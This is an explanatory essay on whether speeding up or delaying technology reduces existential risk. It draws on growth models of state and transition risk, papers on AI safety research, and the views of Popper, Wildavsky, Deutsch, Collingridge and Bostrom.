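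The history of pollution partly supports both sides. Many rich countries cleaned up the smoke in their own cities, where the people who paid for cleaner air also breathed it. They have made much less progress on carbon dioxide, which mostly harms people elsewhere. Most existential risks resemble carbon dioxide in this respect.

### The time of perils

The astronomer Carl Sagan described humanity as passing through a "time of perils", in which people can destroy themselves but have not yet learned to prevent it. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objected that many people assume, without giving good reasons, that this period will end.

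Preventing a catastrophe now secures a vast future only if the risk of extinction later falls and stays low. If the risk stayed at 20% per century, humanity would survive four more centuries on average, and removing all the risk from the present century would raise that average only to five. For humanity to last a million years on average, the risk would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000 per century.

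Thorstad's targets included the original 2020 version of the model, which Aschenbrenner wrote alone. In that version, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), inventors choose between ordinary technology and safety technology, and a larger economy is more dangerous if nothing else changes. Thorstad objected that people who believe in a time of perils mostly fear new technologies, such as engineered pathogens, rather than higher consumption.

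Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their newer model withstands this criticism, which seems right because risk in that model grows with the level of technology. They have also answered the complaint that nobody gives a reason for the danger to end, since the wealth effect is a reason to think that risk could fall. Showing that it will fall would take evidence about real governments. They themselves say that without such a response from policymakers, supporters of faster progress would be relying on blind hope.

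The case for hurrying has a second defence, which works even if a safe future is unlikely. If the danger never ends, catastrophe is certain at any speed, so hurrying does no harm. If the danger does end, hurrying helps. So people seem to have nothing to lose by hurrying.

But they could lose time. Suppose the second stage of the earlier example lasts forever, with a hazard rate of 0.4% per year. If people stayed in the first stage, humanity would last 1,000 years on average. If they moved on after 50 years, it would last about 287 years, and if they moved on after 25, about 269. The chance of surviving forever is zero in all three cases, but most people would prefer the 1,000 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can shorten humanity's life expectancy when γ is below 1.

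A temporary peak in risk can also be a reason to stop for a very long time, if it is high enough. A commenter in *leopold aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, a forum discussion, argued that stagnation might be better if people now face little risk and would have to pass through much greater risk to reach safety. Suppose that today's hazard rate is 0.01% per year instead of 0.1%, and the later stages stay the same. Humanity could then halt for 2,550 years before building up as much risk as it would by continuing at normal speed, which would leave a long time to find another route to safety, such as a lasting political settlement.

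### When development itself is the danger

All these examples involve only state risk, but developing new technology can also bring transition risk. In a 2016 paper, the economist Charles Jones compared developing new technology to Russian roulette. Each new technology is a pull of the trigger, and a society that stops has put the gun down. In his model, people may decide as they grow richer that they have enough and that another new technology is not worth the risk.

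In Jones's model, halting experiments is perfectly safe, but running them more slowly doesn't reduce the risk. Ten experiments that each have a 1% chance of ending humanity leave a 90% chance of survival, whether they take ten years or twenty. Jones's 2024 paper on AI treats risk similarly. According to *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, he concludes that people should be very cautious about developing AI for economic benefits alone but might accept more risk if AI lengthened their lives. Bostrom's case for an early launch also depends on longer lives.

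Trammell and Aschenbrenner generalise Jones's model by making the yearly hazard rate proportional to the speed of development raised to a power ζ. Suppose people complete the ten experiments in half the time. If ζ is 1, the hazard rate doubles but people face it for half as long, so cumulative risk stays at 0.1. If ζ is 2, perhaps because hurried laboratories make more mistakes, the hazard rate quadruples and cumulative risk rises to 0.2. If ζ is 0.5, cumulative risk falls to about 0.07.

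Safety measures can make speed less harmful. A city that monitors its wastewater for new viruses can watch for leaks from ten laboratories almost as cheaply as from one, so running risky experiments at the same time spreads the cost of protection. But each laboratory still needs its own air filters. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that their formula overstates the savings from shared protection. They conclude that the effect of speed on transition risk is ambiguous.

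Real societies face both state risk and transition risk. In a December 2025 revision of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) claim that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, they say, faster growth makes people both richer and safer. The paper's explanation, as quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, is that slow growth prolongs state risk while fast growth can increase transition risk, so the safest growth rate may lie between the two. It is always above zero if there is any state risk.

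The three-stage example shows how much this leaves open. State risk is 0.30 at today's speed and falls in proportion as speed rises. Add a transition risk with ζ = 2, so that it doubles when speed doubles. The chances of survival are:

| Speed compared with today | Transition risk of 0.1 at today's speed | Transition risk of 1.2 at today's speed |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 29% | 22% |
| Half | 52% | 30% |
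| Same | 67% | 22% |
| Double | 70% | 8% |
| Four times | 62% | 1% |

The safest speed is about 1.7 times today's with the smaller transition risk and half today's with the larger one. Both speeds are above zero, so people could accept the 2025 claim and still disagree about whether to speed up or slow down. To settle that, they would need to know how dangerous existing technologies are, how dangerous new ones will be, and how much haste adds to the danger.

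2PM concludes that slowing progress usually makes the collapse of civilization more likely. This follows only if progress is now slower than the safest speed. The 2025 claim also concerns a lasting rate of growth, so it counts against stopping forever. But growth over the century could still be positive if people paused one technology for ten years.

### What else changes while people wait

In the simplest version of the model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, so a ten-year pause does nothing to make the later stages safer. In practice, governments might sign a treaty during those years, or researchers might learn to contain a pathogen better. In the three-stage example, a ten-year pause in the first stage adds 0.01 to cumulative risk, while the two later stages contribute 0.25. The pause is therefore worthwhile if people use it to cut the later risk by more than 4%.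 If the pause came at the start of the second stage, they would have to cut it by more than 16%.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which faster technological growth is disastrous. The hazard rate is A ÷ (1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and t is the number of years from now. The denominator represents policies and safety tools that improve with time, however fast other technology advances. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, cumulative risk is 2 and the chance of long-run survival is about 14%. If A grows as (1 + t)^1.5, cumulative risk is infinite and the chance of long-run survival is zero.

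Their main result therefore holds only if everything that affects risk speeds up together. Speeding up some technologies and not others can have different effects. Faster, Please! takes the 2024 paper to mean that slowing AI may be the greatest risk, but the paper doesn't support such a strong claim about a single technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also deny that their paper makes a case against regulating risky technologies, since growth reduces risk in their model partly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

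Two other papers apply the distinction between state risk and transition risk to advanced AI, and also account for safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) starts from a 75% chance of catastrophe, with half of the cumulative risk coming from state risk. If developers went half as fast and learned nothing more about safety, the chance of catastrophe would rise to about 87%. But in this model safety research reduces later risks, and slower development leaves more time for it. Slowing down therefore helps on balance only if the research is productive enough.

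Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a developer that spends up to a year on safety research and then repeats its original development path at the original speed. In one scenario, this plan cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%, even if safety research is little more productive than the minimum the plan requires. The developer's customers lose about 13% of the value they would have received over five years. These figures depend on judgements from a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

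McAleese (2022) offers a simpler rule of thumb for AI. Delaying it tends to make humanity safer if the risk from AI is high compared with the sum of all other existential risks, and less safe if that risk is comparatively low. The comparison matters because safety work can only remove risk that the AI poses.

Ord puts the risk from AI over the next century at 1 in 10, and his estimates for the other human-made risks add up to about 9%, or 0.09% per year. A ten-year delay would add 0.9 percentage points of other risk, so it would be worthwhile if safety researchers used the time to remove more than 9% of the risk from AI. If the risk from AI were 1 in 100, they would have to remove more than 90% of it.

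## Why safety is said to come from trial and error

The calculations above often assumed that people could use a delay to make a technology safer. Supporters of the trial-and-error argument doubt that people can learn enough to do so without using the technology. Their reasoning goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper, and Wildavsky and Deutsch applied it to dangerous technology.

### Popper on learning from mistakes

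Popper held that knowledge grows by conjecture and refutation. Someone guesses how part of the world works, and others look for observations that contradict the guess. If they find any, they look for a better guess. No number of successes can prove a general theory true, but a single failure can show that something in it is wrong.

Popper extended this idea to politics in *Ideal and Reality in Society*, a 1940 lecture reprinted for software developers in *Karl Popper on rewrites* (leontrolski, 2022). He contrasted utopian reformers, who design an ideal society and try to rebuild everything to match it, with piecemeal reformers, who choose an urgent evil and change one institution, such as health insurance or the courts. If a piecemeal change goes wrong, the damage is small and the change is easy to adjust. People can usually tell what went wrong, because they changed only one thing.

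Popper argued that even engineers rely on trial and error, and that they can plan an entire factory before building it only because they have already made the mistakes. They build a model and adjust its parts many times before they draw up plans for production.

He also thought that people must be free to complain. Rebuilding a whole country inconveniences nearly everyone, so a dictator who attempts it has to ignore many complaints, including the ones that would have shown him his errors.

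Afisi (2020), in *Re-echoing the Conservatism in Karl Popper's Piecemeal Engineering*, describes Popper as valuing bold theories but urging caution in action. A laboratory that tests one mutation in a weakened virus is following Popper's advice. Popper gives much less support to releasing a new technology everywhere at once.

### Wildavsky after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Wildavsky had recently published an article, "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All", which the accident seemed to refute. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist* dated four days after the accident, Wildavsky (1979) explained why he had not changed his mind.

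He argued against the rule that nobody may try anything until they can show it will cause no harm. People never know exactly how something new will turn out, so the rule would forbid everything new. He thought the steam engine would have failed this test. Even trying to pass it would be extremely expensive, because developers would have to rule out one imaginable harm after another.

Wildavsky's main claim was that without error there is no learning. The first models of a machine are rarely reliable, and early users suffer the failures that lead to improvements for later users. With fewer trials, more errors stay hidden. Suppose each reactor of a certain type has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an accident caused by some unknown fault. A country with 500 such reactors will discover the fault after about two years on average, and a country with five after about 200 years. Each country discovers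 the fault through one accident, but the country with more reactors discovers it sooner, and every reactor it runs afterwards is safer. This reasoning works only if people can withstand the one accident and correct the fault.

Wildavsky also quoted the economist Herbert Simon's remark that "inaction is also action". People who reject a nuclear plant still need electricity, and may get it from coal, which kills people through air pollution. Wildavsky therefore wanted to compare nuclear power with the other sources available within a decade at a price people would pay. He added that expensive energy is especially hard on the poor, whose health depends on becoming less poor.

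### Resilience and anticipation

Wildavsky called the strategy of predicting harm and preventing it *anticipation*, and the strategy of coping with harm after it appears *resilience*. A sea wall is an example of anticipation and protects a town only against the sea. Hospitals, good roads and savings help the same town recover from a flood, an earthquake or an epidemic. In an article for Econlib, Aaron and Adam Wildavsky list the general resources that resilience requires, including knowledge, wealth, energy and communication. Anticipation works only if people know what harm to expect, how likely it is and how to prevent it without making things worse.

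In the 1979 letter, Wildavsky warned that too much anticipation could make disasters rarer but worse. Small firms cannot afford to guard against every conceivable harm, so large organisations take over. When something unexpected happens, these organisations all respond in the same mistaken way, and they have already spent the resources they would need to recover. He preferred to spread the risk over many sources of energy, and said he would want to limit nuclear power if it looked likely to dominate the industry.

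Wildavsky developed these ideas into a book, *Searching for Safety* (1988). According to a review by the sociologist James Short, *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), the book's case for resilience depends on three principles, two of which are that people can never be certain of the consequences of what they do and that safety and harm come from the same things. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Risks in the Modern World* gives Wildavsky's favourite example of this, jogging, which sometimes brings on a fatal heart attack but makes joggers less likely to die of heart disease overall.

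The third principle, the "rule of sacrifice", is that a whole system stays stable only if its parts take risks and sometimes fail. For example, a city's food improves when bad restaurants close. If the government rescued them all, nobody would learn which recipes work. The rule assumes that one failure doesn't cause the next, but Short points out that failures often spread in large, tightly connected systems such as nuclear plants.

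Wildavsky never argued for resilience alone. He wrote in 1979 that leaving everything to it would overwhelm people's ability to respond, and that they should guard in advance against the most likely and the most dangerous harms. By Short's account, the 1988 book recommends anticipation when people can both predict a danger and know what to do about it:

| | People know what to do | People don't know what to do |
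|---|---|---|
| **People can predict the danger** | Anticipation (an asteroid on a known orbit, found decades early) | Mostly resilience (a large volcano that is about to erupt) |
| **People cannot predict the danger** | Mostly resilience (house fires, for which a city keeps a fire brigade) | Resilience (a disease nobody has seen before) |

The examples are only illustrations. The table does not include severity, although Wildavsky had treated it in 1979 as a reason to act in advance. He also accepts in the book that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. Someone could therefore agree with the table and still disagree with him about a danger that is hard to predict but could kill everyone.

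### Deutsch on problems nobody has foreseen

In a talk in Oxford, Deutsch (2005) proposed two sentences worth carving in stone, "problems are inevitable" and "problems are soluble". Problems are inevitable because nobody can foresee everything, including the side effects of earlier solutions. He thinks they are soluble because people could bring about any change that the laws of physics allow, if they knew how. No law of physics forbids turning a sick body into a healthy one, so doctors who cannot cure a disease lack only knowledge. In *The Bright Side*, a passage reprinted from *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch concludes that when people fail, it is always because they "did not know enough, in time".

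Since nobody knows which problem will come next, Deutsch wants people to become better at solving problems in general. He compares relying only on prevention to medicine that teaches people to avoid punches but cannot treat a broken nose. He agrees that prevention is easier than cure, but only when people know what to prevent. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he argues that past societies fell because they were poor and ignorant, using Easter Island as his main example.

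Deutsch also rejects Rees's estimate that civilisation has a 50% chance of surviving this century. He says that survival depends on whether people create the necessary knowledge in time, and that this is not a matter of chance. He draws on Popper's argument, set out in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, that people cannot predict the course of history. What people do depends partly on what they know, and they cannot know a future discovery without having already made it. But people can estimate how often something happens without knowing the details. For example, a drug company can say roughly what share of its trials will fail even though it cannot say which new drug will work.

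Deutsch told Horgan, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, that progress comes only through piecemeal, tentative improvements, as Popper had said. In the same interview he ranked geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, above cutting carbon dioxide emissions. The two positions are hard to reconcile. Deutsch's 2005 talk mentions a swarm of mirrors in space that would deflect sunlight. Engineers could begin with a few mirrors, but the effect would be too small to detect among ordinary changes in the weather. A swarm large enough for them to learn much from would alter the climate for everyone.

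### Turning the precautionary principle on itself

People use the name "precautionary principle" for at least two rules. San Francisco adopted a weak version in 2003. According to the Econlib article, which quotes it, the city may not use a lack of scientific certainty as a reason to postpone protective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. The strong version, Wildavsky's trial without error, forbids any activity until someone has shown that it is safe. According to Bizcommunity, Deutsch calls this "blind pessimism" and contrasts it with "blind optimism", which means acting as if nothing bad will happen.

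In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch tries to show that the strong version requires people to innovate. He begins with the failed civilisations of the past, which knew so little that avoiding new ideas only made them more vulnerable. Nobody can be sure that our civilisation is an exception, with enough knowledge and wealth to safely stop innovating, as pessimists assume. Standing still is therefore not known to be safe, so someone who must avoid everything not known to be safe must avoid that too. They should innovate instead, because that policy would always have helped in the past.

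The legal scholar Cass Sunstein also thinks that the strong principle defeats itself, but he draws the more modest conclusion that it gives no guidance. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he argues that every option carries some risk, so the principle forbids all of them, including doing nothing. In the bird-flu case, it would forbid the experiments because a virus might escape, and it would also forbid banning them because a natural strain might arrive before there is a vaccine.

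Sunstein's version is more convincing because it needs only the premise that every choice has some risk. Deutsch's also assumes that the past is a good guide to which choice is safer. The societies he has in mind could ruin themselves, but none of them could have invented something that killed people on every continent. If we cannot be sure that we know enough, we also cannot be sure that innovation is still as safe as it was for them. The strong principle's failure to justify delay is therefore not a reason to innovate faster.

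The weak version survives both criticisms. Aaron and Adam Wildavsky complain that it ignores the harm regulation can do to health, for example when a ban keeps a safer product off the market. San Francisco's wording doesn't mention this harm, but it doesn't stop the city from considering it. The wording could even support research, because an uncertain threat of a pandemic would be a reason to start work on a vaccine now.

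### Dangers that nobody has listed

Deutsch's claim about unforeseen problems strengthens premise 2 of the exposure argument, that technology removes natural dangers. A list of hazards includes only those someone has thought of. In 1970 nobody knew about HIV, and biologists were studying a family of viruses called retroviruses mainly because some cause cancer in animals. When AIDS appeared in 1981, that research helped scientists find HIV within about two years. An assessment in 1970 that counted only the known dangers the research might remove would have undervalued it.

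The break-even rule for delay should therefore include unlisted dangers. It already does so for natural extinction, because the upper limits on risk based on humanity's long survival cover any unlisted hazard that modern conditions have not made worse.

No such ceiling exists for unlisted human-made dangers. But many of them will come from technologies that do not exist yet, and a halt would prevent those dangers too. The rest are unnoticed side effects of things people already use. Deutsch's example is global warming, which he thinks was probably already unavoidable before anyone knew about it.

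Unlisted dangers therefore count most heavily against a halt to all technology, especially a permanent one. Barnum (2012), reviewing *The Beginning of Infinity*, summarises Deutsch's view that a society that aims to stay the same will eventually die. Crawford, in *Predictions of resource scarcity have a fundamental flaw*, similarly says that people should fear stagnation more than running out of resources. We can't infer much from either claim about a ten-year ban on one kind of experiment.

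### What people can know before they try

Premise 1 of the trial-and-error argument is that nobody can fully know a technology's dangers before people use it. This is true, but people may still know enough to avoid the worst ones. Astronomers ruled out an impact by the asteroid 2024 YR4 by calculating its orbit, and biologists warned against mirror bacteria before anyone had made any.

Global warming is a better example of prediction than Deutsch suggests. He said in 2005 that the best available science in the 1970s was forecasting a new ice age. But Thomas Peterson and colleagues surveyed the papers published between 1965 and 1979 and found 44 that predicted warming and only 7 that predicted cooling. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius had already calculated in 1896 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by about 5 or 6°C. He was roughly right about the size of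 the effect, though he thought people would enjoy the warmer climate.

Short criticises Wildavsky for relying on experience and neglecting basic science, which might have made many dangers easier to predict. Wildavsky had anticipated part of this objection in 1979, when he wrote that if experience is too dangerous, only theory is left, and that theory can suggest an endless number of possible harms. But people can act on just the few for which the science is strong and the damage would be severe.

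Theories also depend on earlier trials. Biologists can explain why mirror bacteria might evade the immune system because they have spent more than a century studying ordinary infections. This supports Popper's claim that all knowledge of the world begins with trial and error, but it also means people can learn about one dangerous technology from trials of safer ones.

### Whether the lesson comes in time

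Premise 2 says that people find and correct dangers by trying the technology. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shows how this can fail. A valve stuck open, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. The same kind of valve had stuck open in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling, but that reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. Engineers at the company that had designed both reactors wrote memos warning that operators elsewhere might make the same mistake. The company had not sent out new instructions by the time of the Three Mile Island accident, so Popper's condition that someone must listen to complaints was not met. After the accident, American nuclear operators set up an institute to share such lessons.

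Slow harms are another problem for trial and error. If the number of people using a product doubles each year, and the product makes them ill after ten years, about 1,000 times as many people will be using it by the time the first users fall ill. In *Is There a Way Out*, the archaeologist Sander van der Leeuw wants to slow innovation for a similar reason. He fears that new information technology produces unintended consequences faster than societies can deal with them. If he is right, slower innovation could let societies learn more from each trial.

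Even if problems are soluble, as Deutsch claims, people may not solve them soon enough. Scientists identified HIV in 1983, but it took until 1996 to develop a treatment that reliably kept patients alive, and there is still no vaccine. A commenter on *Book Review*, a LessWrong discussion of *The Beginning of Infinity*, objected that Deutsch's optimism would still be true if half the world's population died. The commenter is right, and Deutsch could accept the point, because he claims only that enough knowledge would have saved those people.

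One of Deutsch's stories favours delay. A man sentenced to death by a king wins a year's reprieve by promising to teach the king's favourite horse to talk. He explains that within a year the king might die, or the horse might talk. Deutsch tells the story to illustrate openness to ideas that nobody has had yet, but the prisoner has a chance to find one only because he has postponed his execution.

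### Whether wealth buys safety

The evidence for premise 3, that the ability to correct errors grows with knowledge and wealth, looks strong at first. In *Richer is Safer* (1980), Wildavsky observed that between 1870 and 1970 safety from accident and disease rose with every increase in wealth, "except possibly at the highest levels". In a 1981 version, he added British data in which people with lower incomes had higher death rates at every age. The Econlib article reports that annual American deaths from pneumonia and influenza fell from 184 per 100,000 people at the start of the twentieth century to 22 in 2003. It also cites the lawyer Peter Huber's claim that a 15% pay rise does as much for the safety of a 45-year-old factory worker as removing every hazard from his workplace.

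Huber's comparison assumes that higher income causes the lower death rate. Some of the correlation exists because sick people earn less. Education also tends to raise income and improve health.

The better average health of people in rich countries has exceptions, although the Econlib article calls it "a rule without exception". Costa Ricans live at least as long as Americans on average, with far lower incomes. American life expectancy fell between 2014 and 2017 although the economy was growing, largely because of drug overdoses. Historians estimate that life expectancy also fell in Britain's largest industrial towns in the 1830s, before the hundred years Wildavsky describes. Wages were rising then, but sewers and clean water were scarce.

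Typhoid shows how wealth and prevention can work together. The disease killed about 27 Americans per 100,000 each year at the start of the twentieth century, but 0.2 by the late 1940s, before doctors had an antibiotic that worked well against it. In the meantime, cities had filtered and chlorinated their water. A rich country could afford this more easily, but clean water is anticipation in Wildavsky's sense, and governments provided much of it. Short makes a similar point about public health monitoring, and doubts that a government following Wildavsky's advice would have done as much.

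Short also questions whether capitalism deserves the credit that Wildavsky gives it. He cites work by his teacher William Ogburn, who found that technology explained living standards better than private ownership did. Byrne and Martinez (1989), in *Ghastly Science*, go further and call it a capitalist myth that any society can become rich and safe by copying Western institutions. But premise 3 does not depend on capitalism. It requires only that richer and better-informed societies can usually do more about the dangers they discover, and the evidence supports that.

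### Who pays for the errors

Wildavsky counted total benefits and harms, and said little about who receives them. Short thinks this is unfair to people who suffer from other people's experiments and may gain only vague benefits. Someone who lives downwind of an early reactor may have had no choice about the risk, unlike the users of an early machine, who usually chose to buy it.

Wildavsky would reply that rules also have victims, such as the poor family that cannot afford the safer kind of energy. He also favoured the traditional rule that careless people must pay for the harm they cause, which he saw as a form of resilience because the remedy came after the harm and fitted each case. He complained that American courts had begun to hold companies liable even when they had not been careless, and so discouraged them from offering new products. Short argues in response that the older law was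 often callous, and that courts have never dealt well with injuries that take years to appear.

Unfairness also hinders learning, because decision-makers who do not suffer from their errors have less reason to correct or even admit them. Short describes a case that the sociologist Lee Clarke had studied. In 1981, an electrical fire in a state office building in Binghamton, New York, sent toxic soot throughout the building and into the streets. According to Clarke, proper seals on the ventilation shafts would have kept the soot in one room. The state's fire code required such seals, but the state had exempted its own buildings.

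## Errors that cannot be survived

Wildavsky's case for resilience depends on people being able to recover from a mistake and learn from it. A country with 500 reactors can lose one and improve the other 499. Premise 4 of the trial-and-error argument is the similar claim that humanity as a whole can survive the errors it makes.

Bostrom rejected trial and error for the worst errors. In *Existential risks* he sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and human extinction is global and terminal. People learned to cope with poisonous foods, car accidents and influenza because these happened many times and killed only some people, so others could learn from them. With a global, terminal disaster, he wrote, "there is no opportunity to learn from errors", so people have to foresee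 it and act beforehand, even if this is expensive.

People can't learn from an error that kills them, but they can learn from lesser failures. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, so in 1963 the two governments set up a direct line. They learned something about preventing nuclear war without having to fight one first. How far premise 4 holds therefore depends on how much people can learn from small errors before they make a fatal one.

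### How the risk of ruin adds up

Suppose that each trial of a new technology has a 1% chance of ruin, meaning a disaster from which nobody recovers. The chance of surviving 100 trials is

0.99^100 ≈ 37%.

After 500 trials it is below 1%, and it keeps falling towards zero.

Now suppose that people learn enough from each trial to cut the next one's risk by a tenth. The risks are then 1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on, which add up to no more than 1% ÷ 0.1 = 10% however many trials follow. The chance of survival therefore never falls below about 90%. In general, if the first trial has risk p and the lessons from each trial cut the next one's risk by a fraction r, cumulative risk never exceeds about p ÷ r.

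| Fall in risk after each trial | Chance of surviving 100 trials | Chance of surviving any number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0% |
| 1% | 53% | 37% |
| 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 98% | 98% |

Lessons have to come from smaller failures, because no one can learn from ruin. Suppose each trial also has a 30% chance of a small failure, such as a leak that makes one technician ill, and that correcting its cause cuts the risk of ruin by a third. On average, this again cuts the risk by a tenth per trial, and the chance of surviving forever is about 90%. If small failures were ten times rarer, people would have fewer opportunities to correct the fault before it ruined them, and their chance of surviving forever would be about 40%. So if two technologies start with the same 1% risk of ruin, the one with fewer small failures is more dangerous in the long run.

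People must also notice the small failures, and those failures must be related to the large one. If the technician fell ill because of a torn glove, better gloves will prevent the next such illness, but they will not help much if the real danger is a mutation that lets the virus spread through the air.

A clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If each trial carries a 1% risk of ruin, people still have more than a one-in-three chance of avoiding ruin through 100 trials. It would take about 300 clean trials to make a 1% risk hard to believe. An article published by IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, claims that humanity is too weak to annihilate itself but strong enough to recover from errors made in the normal advance of science. History is consistent with this claim, but also with a modest risk and some luck, and it includes only technologies people have already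 tried.

### Four conditions that make learning harder

In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) asked why risky civilian technologies had caused no catastrophe in the United States. They accepted that people need trial and error to make complex decisions, but listed four features of environmental dangers that make it work badly.

1. The trial may cover a very large area, even the whole Earth, so that an error endangers billions of people.
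2. The harm may be irreversible. A polluted aquifer can take centuries to recover.
3. The evidence may come late. Persuasive evidence of the harm from the insecticide DDT took about 25 years to accumulate, and evidence on lead and asbestos took longer.
4. There may be too many hazards to watch. American businesses were using more than 60,000 chemicals in the 1980s.

An agency that thoroughly tested 100 chemicals a year would need 600 years to test 60,000. It could not easily start with the most dangerous ones, because identifying them would take much of the same testing.

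Given these conditions, Morone and Woodhouse expected to find a bad record, and the history of pesticides surprised them. Soon after farmers began spraying in the 1870s, beekeepers noticed that their bees were dying. To check, entomologists enclosed a tree and its bees in netting and sprayed it as usual, and most of the bees died. By the 1890s experts were telling farmers not to spray until the blossom was over. Orchard owners quickly complied because they needed the bees to pollinate their trees.

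Arsenic took much longer. People suspected in the 1860s that it might damage the soil, but crop yields were rising and farmers kept using it. By the 1920s the soil in some orchards contained more than forty times the natural amount, and young trees were dying. In 1925 and 1926 British newspapers attacked American growers over arsenic on imported apples, and exporters began to limit it. In 1970, DDT residues in American food were still close to the official limit. By the 1980s, typical intake of malathion, a newer pesticide that breaks down faster, was below 1% of its limit. Morone and Woodhouse conclude that late evidence slowed the learning but did not prevent it.

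The first two conditions were largely absent in this case. Each orchard was a separate trial, so poisoned soil in one did not poison the next. Most of the damage was also reversible, at least over decades. The book leaves out military technology and counts a threat as severe if it could kill thousands of people a year, so its cases are far smaller than an existential catastrophe. It also covers only the United States, but in 1984 a leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed several thousand people.

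### Too early to know, too late to change

Late evidence causes a further problem, which the technology scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. In a passage quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, he argues that people cannot know enough about a technology's harms to justify controlling it while control is still easy. By the time they do know, control "has become costly and slow". *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that control becomes harder because people and institutions have adjusted to the technology by then, and some have an interest in keeping it. Builders, for example, had put asbestos into millions of buildings before governments banned it, and owners are still paying to remove it.

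The dilemma counts against adopting a technology everywhere at once, because the evidence then arrives when change is hardest. It also counts against a delay in which people learn nothing.

According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge advised choosing technologies that are easy to correct, keeping alternatives available, and preferring many small units to a few very large ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure. A town that finds a fault in one of its twenty small power stations can shut that station down and still have electricity, while a town with a single large station may decide to keep running it despite the fault. But small units are not always safer. A contagious virus kept in twenty small laboratories could escape from any of them, so there are more places to guard than if it were kept in one large laboratory.

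He also thought people can avoid big mistakes by using what they know about similar decisions. For instance, they can expect a new chemical that never breaks down to be hard to clean up, even if they don't know exactly what it does to the body.

### The urn of inventions

Collingridge's advice helps if people have time to correct a technology after its harm appears. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers inventions that might not leave time for correction. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back in the urn. He thinks people have avoided drawing a black ball through luck rather than careful policy.

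A nuclear bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment, or over 8,000 people today. The trial-and-error argument assumes that the people who run the trials want to avoid disaster. Learning from mistakes would be little protection against people who destroy cities on purpose.

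The hypothesis itself says that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless they first leave what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He means a world in which governments cannot reliably stop every individual from breaking the law, no reliable way exists to make states cooperate, and people's motives vary widely. He distinguishes four ways in which such a world could be vulnerable:

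| What changes | Bostrom's example | Why disaster follows |
|---|---|---|
| Mass destruction becomes easy | A nuclear bomb made from glass, metal and a battery | A few people want to use it |
| Attacking first becomes safe | A way to track every enemy missile submarine | Each state fears that the other will strike first |
| Small harms add up | Global warming several times as severe as it is | Each person gains by adding a little to the harm |
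| A technology has a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the Earth | Nobody expects it |

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. At today's population, 15% is 1.2 billion people. Billions of others would survive, and he expects that after the loss of a few great cities the public would support very drastic precautions. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if humanity can survive its errors. People who accept premise 4 only in the sense that humanity would survive may be accepting a billion deaths as a way for it to learn.

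Only the hidden danger is an error in the ordinary sense, and Bostrom describes a real case close to this. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first test in 1945 proved them right. In 1954 American scientists calculated that a new hydrogen bomb would explode with the force of about 6 million tonnes of TNT, and were sure it would be less than 8 million. The actual figure was 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The scientists could correct the 1954 calculation afterwards, but nobody would have been left to correct the earlier one if it had been wrong.

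Bostrom rejects an end to all technological development, partly because he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He argues that general protection against black balls would require policing that can stop almost anyone before they act, for example by having everyone wear cameras and microphones that software monitors constantly. It would also require a form of global governance that can restrain states. Neither exists today, and he does not claim that they would be good overall. He admits that such surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government with a bad ideology might never let anyone try an alternative.

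### Whether the cure is worse, and whether there are antidotes

Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about economics and progress, thinks these dangers are reason enough to reject the proposal. In *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, he observes that states caused the disasters that came closest to Bostrom's threshold. The Mongol conquests, for example, may have killed more than 10% of humanity. A world state that watched everyone would have to crush resistance, and it would have a motive to suppress any invention that threatened its power, dangerous or not. It would also want nuclear weapons and advanced AI for itself.

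Popper's objection to utopian reform also applies to a world government. Such a government would be a single trial on all of humanity, and it could silence the people whose complaints would reveal its errors.

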